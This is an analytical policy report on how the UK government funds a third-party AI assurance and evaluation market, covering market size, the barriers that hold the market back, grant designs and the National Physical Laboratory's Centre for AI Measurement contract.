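# Public funding to build a third-party AI evaluation and assurance market

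## What AI assurance is and what governments are trying to build

AI assurance means measuring, evaluating and communicating how far people can trust an AI system or the organisation behind it. AI developers do much of this work on their own products. In recent years, several governments have also tried to grow a market of independent firms and non-profits that do it for others, much as outside accountants audit a company's books. Governments use grants, public laboratories, accreditation, government purchasing and legal duties to build this market. The United Kingdom has the most explicit strategy.

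"Trust" is a loose word for what officials are supposed to fund. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter, three-part definition of assurance, set out earlier by Rosamund Powell and Marion Oswald. Assessors ask whether the system does everything its supplier claims and nothing it should not do, whether it fits established ethical principles and the values of the organisation deploying it, and whether it is legal and suited to the particular setting. They should return to these questions throughout the system's life. The term "assurance" is difficult partly because almost any check on any AI system fits under one of these questions, so jobs that share the name may have very little else in common.

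### Checking a hiring tool and testing a frontier model

Suppose a supermarket chain uses software to rank job applicants, and its managers want to know whether it is biased against women. An assessor could run 1,000 past applications from men and 1,000 from women through the tool and count how many of each reach the shortlist. If 300 men and 210 women do, the selection rates are 30% and 21%, and the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.7. This difference does not prove unlawful discrimination, but it is a reason to look for a cause. For instance, the tool may mark down gaps in employment, which may be more common in women's CVs.

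The buyer is either the supermarket or the software vendor that wants to sell to supermarkets. Both have commercial reasons to pay, such as a lawsuit, a letter from a regulator or difficult questions from a client. Foreign law can be a reason too. UK buyers increasingly consider the EU AI Act and New York's bias audit law when buying assurance, according to *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), the first market survey by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then the ministry in charge. The assessor mostly needs the tool's inputs and outputs, plus some documents on how the supermarket uses the rankings.

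Firms already sell this kind of work. The British Standards Institution (BSI), the UK's national standards body, offers to test clients' algorithms, models and datasets, and measures bias using the international standard ISO/IEC 24027. Karner and colleagues recount that the police outsourced independent tests of the accuracy and bias of live facial recognition to the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute, which subcontracted a private company.

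AI audits vary considerably in what they cover. DSIT cites a study by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a joint body of UK regulators, which found that larger providers tend to audit a system's full lifecycle and give tailored recommendations, while smaller ones tend to offer more hands-off audits of governance. Two companies that have both had an AI audit may therefore hold quite different evidence.

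Suppose a developer is about to release a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the current limit of capability, and an assessor has to find out whether it could help a person make a biological weapon. One way to measure this is to give two groups of people the same harmless stand-in laboratory task, let only one group use the model, and compare how far each group gets. The assessor needs biologists who know which steps are hard, and a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests, since otherwise a low score may only mean that the model declined to answer. The assessor then separately tests the public version, with its safeguards on, to see whether a determined user can get around them. Because safeguards also depend on people, the assessor may want to interview staff and read internal documents about who can switch the protections off.

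An evaluation of an AI model ends with a judgement about the model's capabilities and safeguards. Publishing parts of that judgement would help an attacker. The judgement informs a decision to release the model, hold it back or strengthen its protections.

The customer is much less obvious. The harm would fall mostly on strangers, so a business that subscribes to a chatbot has little reason to pay extra for this kind of test. That leaves the developer or a government. In the UK, the government pays for part of this work through the AI Security Institute (AISI), a public body that tests advanced models for security risks.

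The two jobs also differ in access, the term for what an assessor may see. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) lists the information that assessors may need:

- the stated boundaries of what the system is for;
- its inputs, such as training data, and its outputs;
- the algorithm and the model's parameters;
- the arrangements for monitoring, updating and repairing it;
- documents on how the organisation manages and governs it.

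Some services need only the documents, while others need "white-box" access, meaning a view of the system's inner workings. A bias check on a hiring tool can often be done with the outputs and a few documents, though finding the cause of a disparity may require more. A serious test for weapons risk can require most of the list, as well as a developer willing to hand over a model with its protections off. Confidentiality then becomes a problem for both the developer and the evaluator. AISI, the developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted secure enclaves, which are protected computing environments where an evaluator can work on a model without either side revealing its secrets to the other.

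### Who assesses whom, and what the certificates mean

There are three kinds of AI assessment, depending on who does the assessing. In a first-party assessment, a developer tests its own model. In a second-party assessment, a customer tests a product before buying or using it. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is neither the developer nor the user. An organisation can mix these. For example, Karner and colleagues describe a UK intelligence organisation that runs its reviews and audits in-house and uses external tools only for certain specialist tests.

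An evaluation measures what a system does, while an audit compares claims or practices with stated criteria. In the supermarket example, the evaluation result is that women reach the shortlist at 0.7 times the rate of men. If company policy sets a floor of 0.8, an auditor can report that the tool does not meet that standard.

Certification is a written statement by an independent body that a product, process, person or management system meets a standard. Accreditation sits one level above: a body, usually a national one, confirms that an organisation is competent and impartial enough to test, inspect or certify. In the UK that body is UKAS, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service. The pieces fit together in a chain:

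accreditor (UKAS) → certifier → assessed firm → customer

The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) checks the organisations that certify AI companies. A certifier audits a company's management system against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how an organisation manages its AI, and issues a certificate if the company passes. A customer, such as a supermarket, can then rely on the certificate instead of sending its own auditors. UKAS was still piloting accreditation for this standard when the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published its roadmap in September 2025.

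Such a certificate covers only how the company runs its AI work. A company with a well-run management system can still release a tool that disadvantages women. DSIT excluded the certification of AI products themselves from the scope of its roadmap.

Professional registration applies to individuals, such as a certifier's auditors. An authority checks people's existing skills, knowledge and experience against a professional standard and registers those who meet it, as happens with dentists. DSIT distinguishes this from professional certification, through which a person develops expertise in a specific subject. Registration would give customers some evidence about the people who examined a system, but no direct evidence about the system itself.

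### The size and make-up of the UK market

The government's figures come from the 2024 survey, for which the consultancy Frontier Economics did the economic analysis. DSIT estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK, employing 12,572 people and generating £1.01 billion of gross value added. Gross value added is the value of what firms produce minus the cost of the goods and services they use to produce it. By these estimates, the UK market was larger relative to the size of its economy than those of the United States, Germany and France.

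| Type of supplier | Firms | Share of the 524 |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 225 | 43% |
| Diversified firms | 182 | 35% |
| Specialised AI assurance companies | 84 | 16% |
| In-house adopters | 33 | 6% |

Consultancies are not listed separately. Most are presumably among the diversified firms, for which assurance is one business among several. The specialists are mostly very small or medium-sized companies, yet they account for £0.36 billion of the value added, slightly more than a third.

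The £1.01 billion does not measure what British companies spend on independent testing, because DSIT counts a wider range of products as assurance. It describes two groups: advice, training and procedural tools that help a client set up its own processes, and technical tools for assessing AI systems. The first group includes workshops on writing an AI policy as well as thorough governance reviews.

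The staff numbers look odd because specialists and AI developers employ 96% of the workforce, which leaves around 500 people for the 215 diversified firms, or little more than two each. Either these firms do very little assurance or very few of their staff were counted.

DSIT calls the third-party share of the market "relatively small" but gives no figure, and the share can't be calculated from the published categories. Specialists are the most obvious third-party assessors, but a diversified firm can also assess independently, and so can an AI developer when it examines somebody else's system. The safest reading is that developers are the largest group of suppliers and that independent checking is an unknown minority of the total.

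A few other cautions apply to anyone who wants to use these numbers as a baseline:

- They are older than they look. Contracts Finder (2023), the government's register of public contracts, shows a £159,725 award to Frontier Economics for work between November 2023 and March 2024. If this was the contract for the market study, as seems likely, the data describe the market of that winter.
- DSIT set the 84 specialists against 17 in a 2023 study of the AI sector and concluded that the market had grown significantly. Some of that rise may come from a new study looking harder for assurance companies.
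- In the roadmap DSIT gives both the 524 companies "operating in the market" and an estimate of 161 "UK-based assurance firms", without reconciling them. The gap may reflect foreign firms that sell into the UK.
- The count leaves out non-profits, universities and research organisations, because they do not sell commercially. A non-profit that tests frontier models would not appear in it at all.

Because of that last exclusion, the survey contains almost no information about how many people in the UK could carry out the biological weapons test. It is still a usable, if rough, guide to an industry selling services to ordinary businesses. Even for ordinary products, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) described the assurance landscape as fragmented and the efforts as largely ad hoc.

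### UK policy since 2021

The idea that AI assurance could become its own industry predates the survey and is based largely on the example of cyber security.

- **2021.** The UK government published a first roadmap. It pointed to the cyber security industry, which employed 43,000 full-time workers and contributed nearly £4 billion to the economy in 2019, and expected AI assurance to become a significant economic activity too.
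- **November 2024.** DSIT published the market survey and promised a new roadmap for third-party assurance by the end of that year.
- **September 2025.** The roadmap appeared, some eight months late. It committed the government to a consortium that would prepare the ground for a profession, a framework of skills, and an £11 million innovation fund, and it came with a forecast of £18.8 billion in value added by 2035.
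- **June 2026.** The consortium started work under the leadership of BCS, The Chartered Institute for IT, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium*.
- **July 2026.** A new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT and shared out its functions among other departments.
- **November 2026.** NPL has scheduled the official launch of a Centre for AI Measurement for the 10th.

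The break-up of DSIT makes it somewhat unclear which department is now responsible for the strategy. The Cabinet Office takes over AI strategy, AI adoption in the public sector and AISI, according to its official fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The former business department becomes the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and its responsibilities include new and emerging sectors. The fact sheet does not mention AI assurance. *The fall of DSIT*, a trade press account in Verdict, places AI regulation and research funding with the business department.

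Assurance-market policy has most likely moved to the new business department, along with the brief for AI adoption across the economy and the growth of the AI sector. The best clue is the programme in the National Physical Laboratory's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, in which the deputy director who leads on that brief is listed under the new department and is due to give the government keynote. If so, one department now oversees the market of firms that would check the hiring tool, and a different one runs the institute that tests frontier models.

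DSIT wrote in its roadmap that the innovation fund would help create a flourishing assurance market able to deal with the risks of advancing AI. It also conceded that market incentives to invest in new assurance methods are weak, and described AISI's remit as narrower than assurance across the whole chain of AI suppliers and users. The central question for officials funding this market is whether firms that earn their revenue from everyday compliance work would also become able to assess catastrophic risks from the most capable AI systems, or whether governments have to pay for that ability separately.

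## Finding out what holds the market back

An official funding this market should first work out why companies buy so little third-party assurance, because the possible causes call for different remedies. If customers can't tell a careful auditor from a careless one, a grant for new testing methods won't help them choose. Training more auditors won't help if developers refuse to hand over their models for examination.

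Frontier Economics, which did the economics for the 2024 survey, names four barriers in *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*. Sellers know more about quality than buyers do (information asymmetries), some of the benefit goes to people who don't pay (positive externalities), nobody knows how the AI market will develop, and firms that would all gain from acting together fail to do so (coordination failure). Assurance firms often raise a further problem, access to AI systems.

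### Buyers can't tell good assurance from bad

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described how a market for used cars can fail when sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons") and buyers don't. The same can happen with AI audits. Suppose a thorough audit costs the auditor £40,000 and is worth £50,000 to the client, while a superficial one costs £10,000 and is worth £12,000. The client can't tell them apart and assumes that half of all auditors are thorough, so it offers at most the average value, £31,000. At that price a thorough auditor loses £9,000 on every job, and either leaves the market or starts doing superficial audits. Clients eventually notice and offer no more than £12,000. Thorough audits disappear, even though clients would pay more than they cost if they could recognise them.

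There are signs of this in the UK. Karner and colleagues report that government bodies in defence and security struggle to judge whether assurance companies are any good, and often go back to adapting their own in-house processes. Certificates only help if customers can judge them. One practitioner told the Ada Lovelace Institute that it is hard to know which certificates "just look nice" and which imply real capability.

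The remedy is a signal that a bad auditor can't easily fake, such as accreditation or a public record of past work. But Akerlof's argument depends on the client wanting a thorough audit. A client that only wants a certificate to show others may prefer a superficial audit, and that conflict of interest needs a different remedy.

### Nobody wants to pay for shared methods

Suppose a good set of test cases for CV-screening tools costs £2 million to build and would be worth £100,000 to each of 50 assurance firms. Together the firms would gain £5 million, but no single firm will spend £2 million to gain £100,000. If one did and published the test set, the other 49 could use it for free, and if it kept the set secret, clients couldn't compare its results with other firms' results. The firms could share the cost, but each would rather let the others pay.

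Companies sometimes pay for shared goods. The Ada Lovelace Institute gives the example of Volvo, where an engineer designed the three-point seatbelt in 1959. Volvo ran crash tests to show that the belt worked and waived its patent rights, and other manufacturers adopted the design. But Volvo made its money selling cars, and a reputation for safety helped it sell them. A specialist audit firm has little to sell except its methods and its staff's time.

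Shared methods are therefore more likely to come from AI developers, universities and governments. GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, has already open-sourced one of its tools, a repository for models and their documentation. Relying on developers is riskier. The Ada Lovelace Institute's other example from the car industry is Volkswagen, which fitted its diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests.

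### The harm falls on outsiders

Even a buyer who can recognise a good assessment may not want to pay for it, because most of the benefit goes to other people. The following numbers are invented to illustrate this.

Suppose a frontier model has a 5 in 10,000 chance of contributing to a disaster that would cost society £1 trillion. An outside assessment costing £5 million would lower that chance to 4 in 10,000, because the developer would fix some of what the assessor found.

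The assessment's value to society is the fall in the chance of disaster multiplied by the loss: 1/10,000 × £1 trillion = £100 million, or 20 times its £5 million price. Suppose the developer is worth £20 billion. Its shareholders can't lose more than that, so the assessment is worth only 1/10,000 × £20 billion = £2 million to them. A developer that thinks only about money won't pay £5 million for it.

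The calculation is quite different for the supermarket with the hiring tool. Suppose a faulty tool would cause £2 million of harm. The supermarket would bear £1.5 million of this in compensation, legal fees and repeated recruitment, and the rest would fall on rejected applicants who never find out what happened. An audit costs £20,000 and lowers the chance of this harm from 10% to 5%.

| | Frontier model | Hiring tool |
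|---|---|---|
| Total loss if it goes wrong | £1 trillion | £2 million |
| Loss to the buyer of the assessment | £20 billion | £1.5 million |
| Fall in the chance of the loss | 0.01 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Value of the assessment to society | £100 million | £100,000 |
| Value to the buyer | £2 million | £75,000 |
| Price | £5 million | £20,000 |
| Does the buyer pay? | No | Yes |

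The supermarket receives three quarters of the benefit of its audit and the developer receives 2%. The supermarket doesn't need a subsidy, although it may still need help finding a good auditor.

The result for the frontier model depends on how much the developer is worth. A developer worth £50 billion would just break even on the assessment, while one worth £100 billion would value it at £10 million and buy it. But the larger developer would not buy a second, deeper assessment that cost £20 million and lowered the chance of disaster by another 1 in 10,000, because it would again gain only £10 million, even though society would gain another £100 million. The most valuable developers may therefore pay for some outside checking, but less than would be best for society. The calculation also assumes that a disaster would wipe out the developer. If nobody could prove that its model was to blame,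 its expected loss would be smaller.

The hiring example also depends on the law, which is why legal duties can create customers for audits. If rejected applicants rarely complained, the supermarket might expect to bear only £300,000 of the loss. The audit would then be worth £15,000 to the supermarket, which is less than the price, so it wouldn't buy one.

A bigger market for everyday compliance would not raise the developer's 2% share and could help only by making frontier assessments cheaper. In this example, the price would have to fall from £5 million to below £2 million before the smaller developer bought one.

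### Assessors can't get access

An assurance firm can have skilled staff, good methods and a paying customer, and still fail because it can't see enough of the system. DSIT gives several reasons in the roadmap. A company may want to protect commercial secrets such as its training data, care more about releasing the product, or not realise that its system carries risks. If it doesn't know what an assessor needs, it may worry about handing over too much. Some companies have never recorded the information in a form they could share.

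Poor access also affects which tools firms develop. In the 2024 survey, DSIT argued that outside firms can't build appropriate tools if they don't see how developers make and test their models. It suggested this may help explain why developers are the largest group of assurance suppliers.

Secrecy makes the problem worse in defence and security. Police organisations can't describe their sensitive needs to the whole market, so they tend to go back to the same few vetted companies, according to Karner and colleagues. A new assurance firm may never hear about the work, even if it is better than those companies.

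If an official finds that access to developers' systems is the main obstacle, they will probably need contract terms or legal powers as well as grants. Public money can pay for part of the solution, such as secure computing environments, but it can't make a developer open its systems.

### The four barriers in the UK roadmap

In its roadmap, DSIT names four barriers to the third-party market: quality, skills, information access and innovation. The information access barrier is the problem just described, and the innovation barrier is largely the problem of shared methods. DSIT adds that the UK has few forums where developers, assurance firms and other experts can do research together.

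Assurance firms told DSIT that they struggle to find people with the right mix of knowledge, and smaller firms also struggle to keep them. Research with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, found that firms train their auditors in-house because outside courses are expensive or of little practical use. This is partly another problem of shared goods, since a firm that pays to train an auditor may lose that person to a competitor.

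On quality, DSIT observes that technical standards are still in development and that no UKAS-accredited organisation issues any of the existing certifications of competence in AI assurance. The only number it gives is that "as much as 38%" of AI governance tools may use metrics that could result in harm. That figure comes from a report by the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group, and is much weaker evidence than it sounds.

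*Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023) reviews 18 governance tools in detail. Such a tool can be anything from a questionnaire to a software package. Seven of the 18 (38.9%) mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one of three measures that academic critics consider problematic. Two of these, SHAP and LIME, estimate how much each input contributed to an AI system's output. The third, the US four-fifths rule, treats a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate as a sign of possible discrimination. The supermarket's 0.8 floor in the earlier example has the same form. Kaye and Dixon object to using such measures "off-label", meaning outside the setting they were meant for.

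There are several problems with applying this figure to the UK market:

- Governments and international bodies published all seven tools. They come from Chile, India, Singapore (two), the United States, the Inter-American Development Bank and the OECD. The one British tool among the 18, a data protection toolkit, was not among the seven.
- A mention was enough to count. One of Singapore's tools made the list partly for referring to SHAP and LIME, although the document in question warned that they may themselves introduce bias.
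- The count shows which measures appear in the tools. It doesn't show that anyone came to harm.

In the 2024 survey, DSIT described the finding more accurately than in the roadmap, as the share of the tools assessed that "mention, recommend, or incorporate" problematic metrics. The roadmap leaves out the reference to the tools assessed. The finding supports a concern that official guidance can spread contested measures without much quality control, but it doesn't show how often British assurance firms give bad advice.

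All four barriers are mainly supply-side problems that stop assurance firms from offering a good service. None covers harm to outsiders, even though Frontier Economics had included positive externalities in its own list. The consortium that followed the roadmap has similar priorities. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), its first-year tasks are a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a map of the information that assessors need. These may all be useful, but none directly increases demand for assurance.

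### Whether the real shortage is of customers

In 2024, DSIT treated weak demand as a separate barrier. The survey work behind its report that year included 1,347 business leaders, and only 44% of respondents felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI systems complied with existing UK rules. Nearly all (98%) knew about risk assessments, while 62% knew about bias audits and 35% about red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. DSIT concluded that poor understanding of AI risks, and of what assurance can do about them, was holding back demand. It also expected demand to rise as more companies use AI, which may be why the roadmap doesn't list weak demand among its four barriers.

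Other organisations still consider demand a serious problem. Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* argues that demand for independent assurance is lower than its value warrants. The Ada Lovelace Institute, working with the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit, interviewed 15 people who work in or closely with AI assurance. Two thought companies had too little incentive to adopt assurance without regulation and legal liability. Two also thought the market was better developed in industries that already have strict rules, and one of these said auditors were finding a lot of work in banking, healthcare and manufacturing.

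Some interviewees described demand from businesses themselves. A multinational consulting firm had asked a smaller company to get certified, which was hard work but then allowed the company to do business with the consulting firm's competitors too. The Institute still warned that market demand alone may be too scattered or weak to support the profession.

These interviews help explain how demand arises, but they can't show how much of it there is. There were only fifteen interviewees, and some would profit from the policies they favour. For example, the interviewee who called for mandatory annual audits works on audit certification. Much of DSIT's evidence on skills and access has a similar weakness because it comes from assurance firms, which may find it easier to blame a lack of staff or access than a lack of interest in what they sell.

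The defence and security study complicates the argument. Karner and colleagues also conducted 15 interviews, between August and October 2025, and found "clear demand" for assurance. That fits the worked example, because a military or intelligence organisation suffers directly when its own AI fails. Yet these organisations still struggle to buy it. The study lists eight challenges on the demand side and six on the supply side, including the following:

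- Some buyers assume that suppliers have already assured any system they purchase.
- Procurement staff may not know what evidence they can ask a supplier for.
- Much of the money for autonomous systems in UK defence won't arrive until 2027. One interviewee complained that buying models in the same way as tanks would produce "one model a decade".
- Assurance firms hesitate to develop services for defence if they don't know whether a project will survive its pilot.

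Some of the eight demand challenges and six supply challenges describe the same problem, so the higher count doesn't mean that demand is the bigger problem. Without certification, for instance, a good firm can't prove its quality and a buyer can't recognise it. The study does show that a customer can badly want assurance and still not sign a contract for it.

Karner and colleagues also heard that assurance providers focus on frontier AI, while defence and security organisations need help with a wider range of systems. If this mismatch is common elsewhere, more funding for frontier methods could leave many ordinary customers without a suitable supplier.

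### A test for telling the two shortages apart

Published studies seem to disagree about whether supply or demand is lagging. Frontier Economics' interviewees said that supply lags behind possible demand, while the Ada Lovelace Institute, citing a study by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, says that demand for third-party assurance has lagged behind supply. Both could be right, because "possible" demand includes customers who might buy under better conditions but aren't buying now. DSIT estimates that possible spending exceeds the market's current turnover by between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion, but for the same reason, customers wouldn't necessarily spend that money if there were more suppliers.

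A simple test is to ask assurance firms why they didn't do the last ten jobs they hoped to get. If they turned the work down because they had no staff, there is a shortage of suppliers. If the client decided to buy nothing, there is a shortage of customers. Losing a job to a much cheaper audit when the client couldn't compare quality points to the lemons problem. Losing one because the client wanted an assessment but wouldn't open its systems points to a problem with access.

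An official can check these answers against what happens in the market:

| | Too few suppliers | Too few customers |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time for an assessment | Long | Short |
| Fees and auditors' pay | Rising | Flat or falling |
| Response to a public tender | Few qualified bids | Many qualified bids |
| After a subsidised pilot ends | Clients pay the full price | Clients stop buying |

Pay data can help show whether firms that complain about skills face a shortage of qualified people or too little spending by clients. If firms offer more money and still can't hire, the right people are probably scarce. If they can't afford to offer more because clients pay so little, training more auditors will mostly add to the number looking for work. DSIT publishes no figures on fees, waiting times or lost jobs in its survey or roadmap, so its evidence can't show which problem is worse.

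Officials should run the test separately for everyday compliance and frontier risk, because combined results could hide a shortage of customers in one and a shortage of suppliers in the other. They should also speak to companies that have never contacted an assurance firm, since the firms can't provide information about them. There are few enough frontier developers that officials can ask each one how much it spent on outside assessments last year, which assessments it turned down, and why.

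## Grants, pilots and public measurement laboratories

If assurance firms lack good methods or tools, the government can pay for better ones. The money can go to companies as grants, to trials in which testers work on customers' real systems, or to a public laboratory that develops methods for everyone. This spending increases the supply of assurance, so it will do little if the problem is a shortage of customers.

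### Choosing how to spend the money

An open competition lets officials find good teams they didn't know about and compare their prices, but it takes months and uses up applicants' time. If 60 teams each spend £5,000 of staff time applying for four grants worth £500,000 in total, their applications cost £300,000, or 60% of the money awarded. A direct award to a chosen supplier avoids this cost, but officials don't find out whether another organisation had a better idea. It makes most sense when only one organisation can do the work.

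Small grants let officials try many ideas and drop the failures cheaply. But a £125,000 grant pays for perhaps one or two specialists for a year, and the team may break up when the money runs out. A single institution given the whole budget can keep its staff together for longer and update a test set as AI systems change, but if it chooses the wrong problems, it spends all the money on them.

Officials also have to decide who will own the results. The UK's £100 million Sovereign AI R&D Procurement Scheme, which opened its first competitions on 31 August 2026, pays British start-ups to work on problems in areas such as health and national security. Companies keep their intellectual property and can receive some of the money upfront, according to HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026). These terms help a small firm turn a prototype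 into a product, but they would be a poor fit for a shared set of test cases, because the owner could charge rivals for it or keep it secret. A grant for shared methods should normally require the recipient to publish them.

Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, often asks companies to pay part of a project's cost. Its *AI Champions* (2026), a £3 million competition for small and medium-sized businesses, covers up to 70% of the cost of projects with budgets between £150,000 and £250,000. A company with a £200,000 project could receive up to £140,000, and it probably won't risk the other £60,000 unless it expects to sell something.

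Matching grants work badly for shared methods. A 70% grant for the £2 million test set in the previous section would leave £600,000 to pay, six times what the test set is worth to any one firm. At least six firms would still have to split the bill, which is the problem the grant was meant to solve. Matching grants also favour companies with cash reserves, while many of the UK's specialist assurance firms are very small.

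Funders can also filter applicants by asking them to bring a customer. Innovate UK's *AI solutions to develop AI competencies in key sectors*, which offers grants of £50,000 to £100,000, requires each applicant to name an end user who will pilot the product. For an assurance firm, this could also secure access to a real system for testing. But a friendly company may agree to a free pilot and never buy anything afterwards. Asking it to pay even a quarter of the bill would give officials better evidence of interest.

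Frontier risk work often has no such customer, and AISI's 2025 grants for AI security instead prioritised ideas that would not go ahead without a grant, according to DSIT (2025).

### The Fairness Innovation Challenge

The UK tried small competitive grants in its Fairness Innovation Challenge. DSIT and Innovate UK gave four teams over £500,000 in total to find and reduce bias in AI systems. The work ended in March 2025.

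- King's College London worked on an early-warning system that predicts cardiac arrests on hospital wards.
- Coefficient Systems, a data science company, worked on automated CV screening, the same kind of tool as the supermarket's.
- The Open University worked on AI systems in higher education.
- The Alan Turing Institute worked on a fairness toolkit for finance, covering smaller firms and large language models.

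The data protection and equality regulators supported the challenge. In some cases their advice may have been as useful as the grant money, because a team testing for bias needs information on people's sex or ethnicity and may not know when the law allows it to use such data.

It is unclear how many organisations use the four teams' work today. Only one recipient was a company, and the others had less reason to look for customers. University researchers advance their careers by publishing papers, and a research group may have nobody to update a tool when a hospital changes its records software. DSIT's market survey also leaves out universities and research organisations, so three of the teams could have done excellent work without adding to the market as DSIT measures it.

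In a future challenge, officials could hold back a fifth of each grant until an organisation outside the team has used the tool on a live system. On a £125,000 grant, that is £25,000, enough to pay for some of the installation and support. Officials would also have a record of who had used each tool.

### Singapore's matching of testers and customers

In February 2025, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the country's digital sector, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot with the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit it had set up. They matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The testers examined whole applications, such as a hospital's tool for summarising medical reports, rather than the general-purpose models inside them.

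The organisers published their lessons that May. One was that testers should choose what to test based on the customer's circumstances, since an error that hardly matters in a shopping assistant may be dangerous in a hospital. Another was that customers rarely had suitable test data, so someone had to create it.

Checking only the final answers was often not enough. For example, if a chatbot looks up a company's documents before answering, a tester needs to see which documents it found, because it may have misread the right page or correctly summarised the wrong one. Testers could use a second AI model to grade large numbers of answers, but they had to check its grades against those given by people.

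These lessons are useful across the market, but a firm that learns them on a private job has no reason to tell its rivals. The organisers could publish what all the pairs found. Matching customers with testers also dealt with part of the access problem, because each customer had agreed to let a tester in.

The pilot is weaker evidence about demand. The 17 organisations volunteered, and some testers may have accepted low fees in return for publicity and experience. Officials who want to copy the design should find out who paid for the testing in each pair and how many customers later bought another test at full price. If most did, a short subsidy may be enough to start a market.

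In July 2025 IMDA and the foundation followed the pilot with a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. It also covers AI agents, which take actions as well as producing text, and risks such as leaks of private data and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the AI reads.

An organisation that has bought a chatbot can let a tester examine its own application, but it usually can't give the tester direct access to the underlying model. Matching testers with such organisations therefore does little to help an evaluator who needs a frontier developer's model with its safeguards off.

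### Whether the UK's £11 million fund ever opened

The UK's AI Assurance Innovation Fund is harder to follow, partly because official descriptions of it differ. In a written parliamentary statement, the government said the fund would focus on the eight sectors of its industrial strategy, which include manufacturing, finance and defence. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to a parliamentary question, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), described it as support for new techniques for "the most capable AI systems".

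These aims only partly overlap. A better way to test a bank's credit-scoring software would help one of the eight sectors but has little to do with the most capable systems.

DSIT announced in September 2025 that the first round of the £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund would open for applications in spring 2026, and the UK Government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) update of 29 January repeated that date. The round probably did not open on time. Six months after the update, the OECD's database entry, *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), still described the whole £11 million as money that the fund "will issue". The entry deserves limited weight because it also gives the fund's start year as 2023, although DSIT announced the fund in 2025.

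The best indication that no round opened in spring is techUK's *One year on* (2026), the trade association's programme for an industry meeting on 28 September. It includes a discussion of what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications". If a round had opened in spring, officials would normally have had winners to announce by then.

### The contract with the National Physical Laboratory

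By spring 2026, DSIT had probably already committed most of the £11 million to one organisation. On 21 January it signed a contract with NPL for a Centre for AI Measurement. The contract is worth £10.5 million before VAT (£12.6 million with it) and runs from 1 April 2026 to 31 March 2030. According to DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), the official contract notice, NPL has four tasks:

- set up a centre of excellence that speeds up the creation of new tools for testing and evaluating AI;
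- run research on good practice, evaluation and performance measures, with a focus on highly capable systems;
- help industry develop, validate and verify new assurance products and services;
- coordinate the sharing of knowledge between the assurance sector, measurement researchers and international partners.

DSIT made the award directly, without a competition. In a notice of 7 January, it justified this on technical grounds and "the lack of reasonable alternatives". It published the award decision half an hour later. DSIT says the standstill period, in which a rival can challenge an award before the parties sign, ended on 16 January.

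NPL is the UK's national metrology institute, the body responsible for the country's measurement standards, and it points out that each country has only one. This is a good reason to give it the research on measurement, but a weaker reason to give it the work with industry and the coordination of the sector, which a university, the Alan Turing Institute or a trade association might also have wanted. DSIT could have awarded the research directly and held a competition for the rest. Officials would have had more than one contract to manage, but they would have found out what other organisations could offer.

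The performance indicators in the contract notice are modest. NPL must produce at least three research outputs a year and have at least three collaborative research projects "and/or" industry events in total. Another indicator covers events and external engagements. NPL reports on its results every 12 months.

The contract pays NPL an average of about £2.6 million a year. If the Centre produced only the minimum of 12 research outputs over four years, the contract would pay £875,000 per output, although the money also has to cover the other tasks. NPL could apparently meet the target for projects and events with three events and no joint research. The full contract may contain stricter targets, but an official couldn't learn from these indicators whether any assurance firm uses the Centre's methods.

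### How much money is left for firms

Public descriptions conflict on whether the Centre's £10.5 million comes out of the fund's £11 million. On 29 January, when the government announced the Centre, NPL called it "a cornerstone" of the fund. ITPro's trade press report, *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future*, describes it as part of the fund, as does Crick's (2026) blog post on the Centre's plans, *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*. But the government's progress report of 29 January lists the fund and the Centre separately, as does Narayan's answer in March.

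The difference matters a lot to firms seeking grants. The table uses £125,000, roughly the average award in the Fairness Innovation Challenge.

| | Contract comes out of the fund | Contract is separate |
|---|---|---|
| Total public money | £11 million | £21.5 million |
| Left for other projects | £0.5 million | £11 million |
| Number of £125,000 grants | 4 | 88 |

The contract most likely comes out of the fund, because NPL's description would be odd otherwise and the two sums are very close. The separate listings prove little, because a government can present a fund and its largest project as two achievements. There is still some doubt, because with VAT the contract costs £1.6 million more than the fund contains. The sums fit only if DSIT left VAT out of its budget or could reclaim it.

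The £10.5 million that DSIT allocated to one laboratory would have been enough to give £125,000 to each of the 84 specialist assurance companies in its market survey. An even split would have been a poor use of the money, since some of the companies presumably had no good project to fund.

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) may pass some of the money on. It promised to explain at the Centre's official launch on 10 November 2026 how organisations could work with the Centre, including through "future funding and support opportunities", but the launch programme gives no amounts or dates for these. The programme divides the Centre's work into the science of measuring AI, helping industry try out new assurance methods, and coordination across the sector. These areas largely repeat the tasks in the contract. The agenda is more specific about measurement protocols, with two short talks by NPL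 scientists, and includes a panel discussion with a deputy director of AISI.

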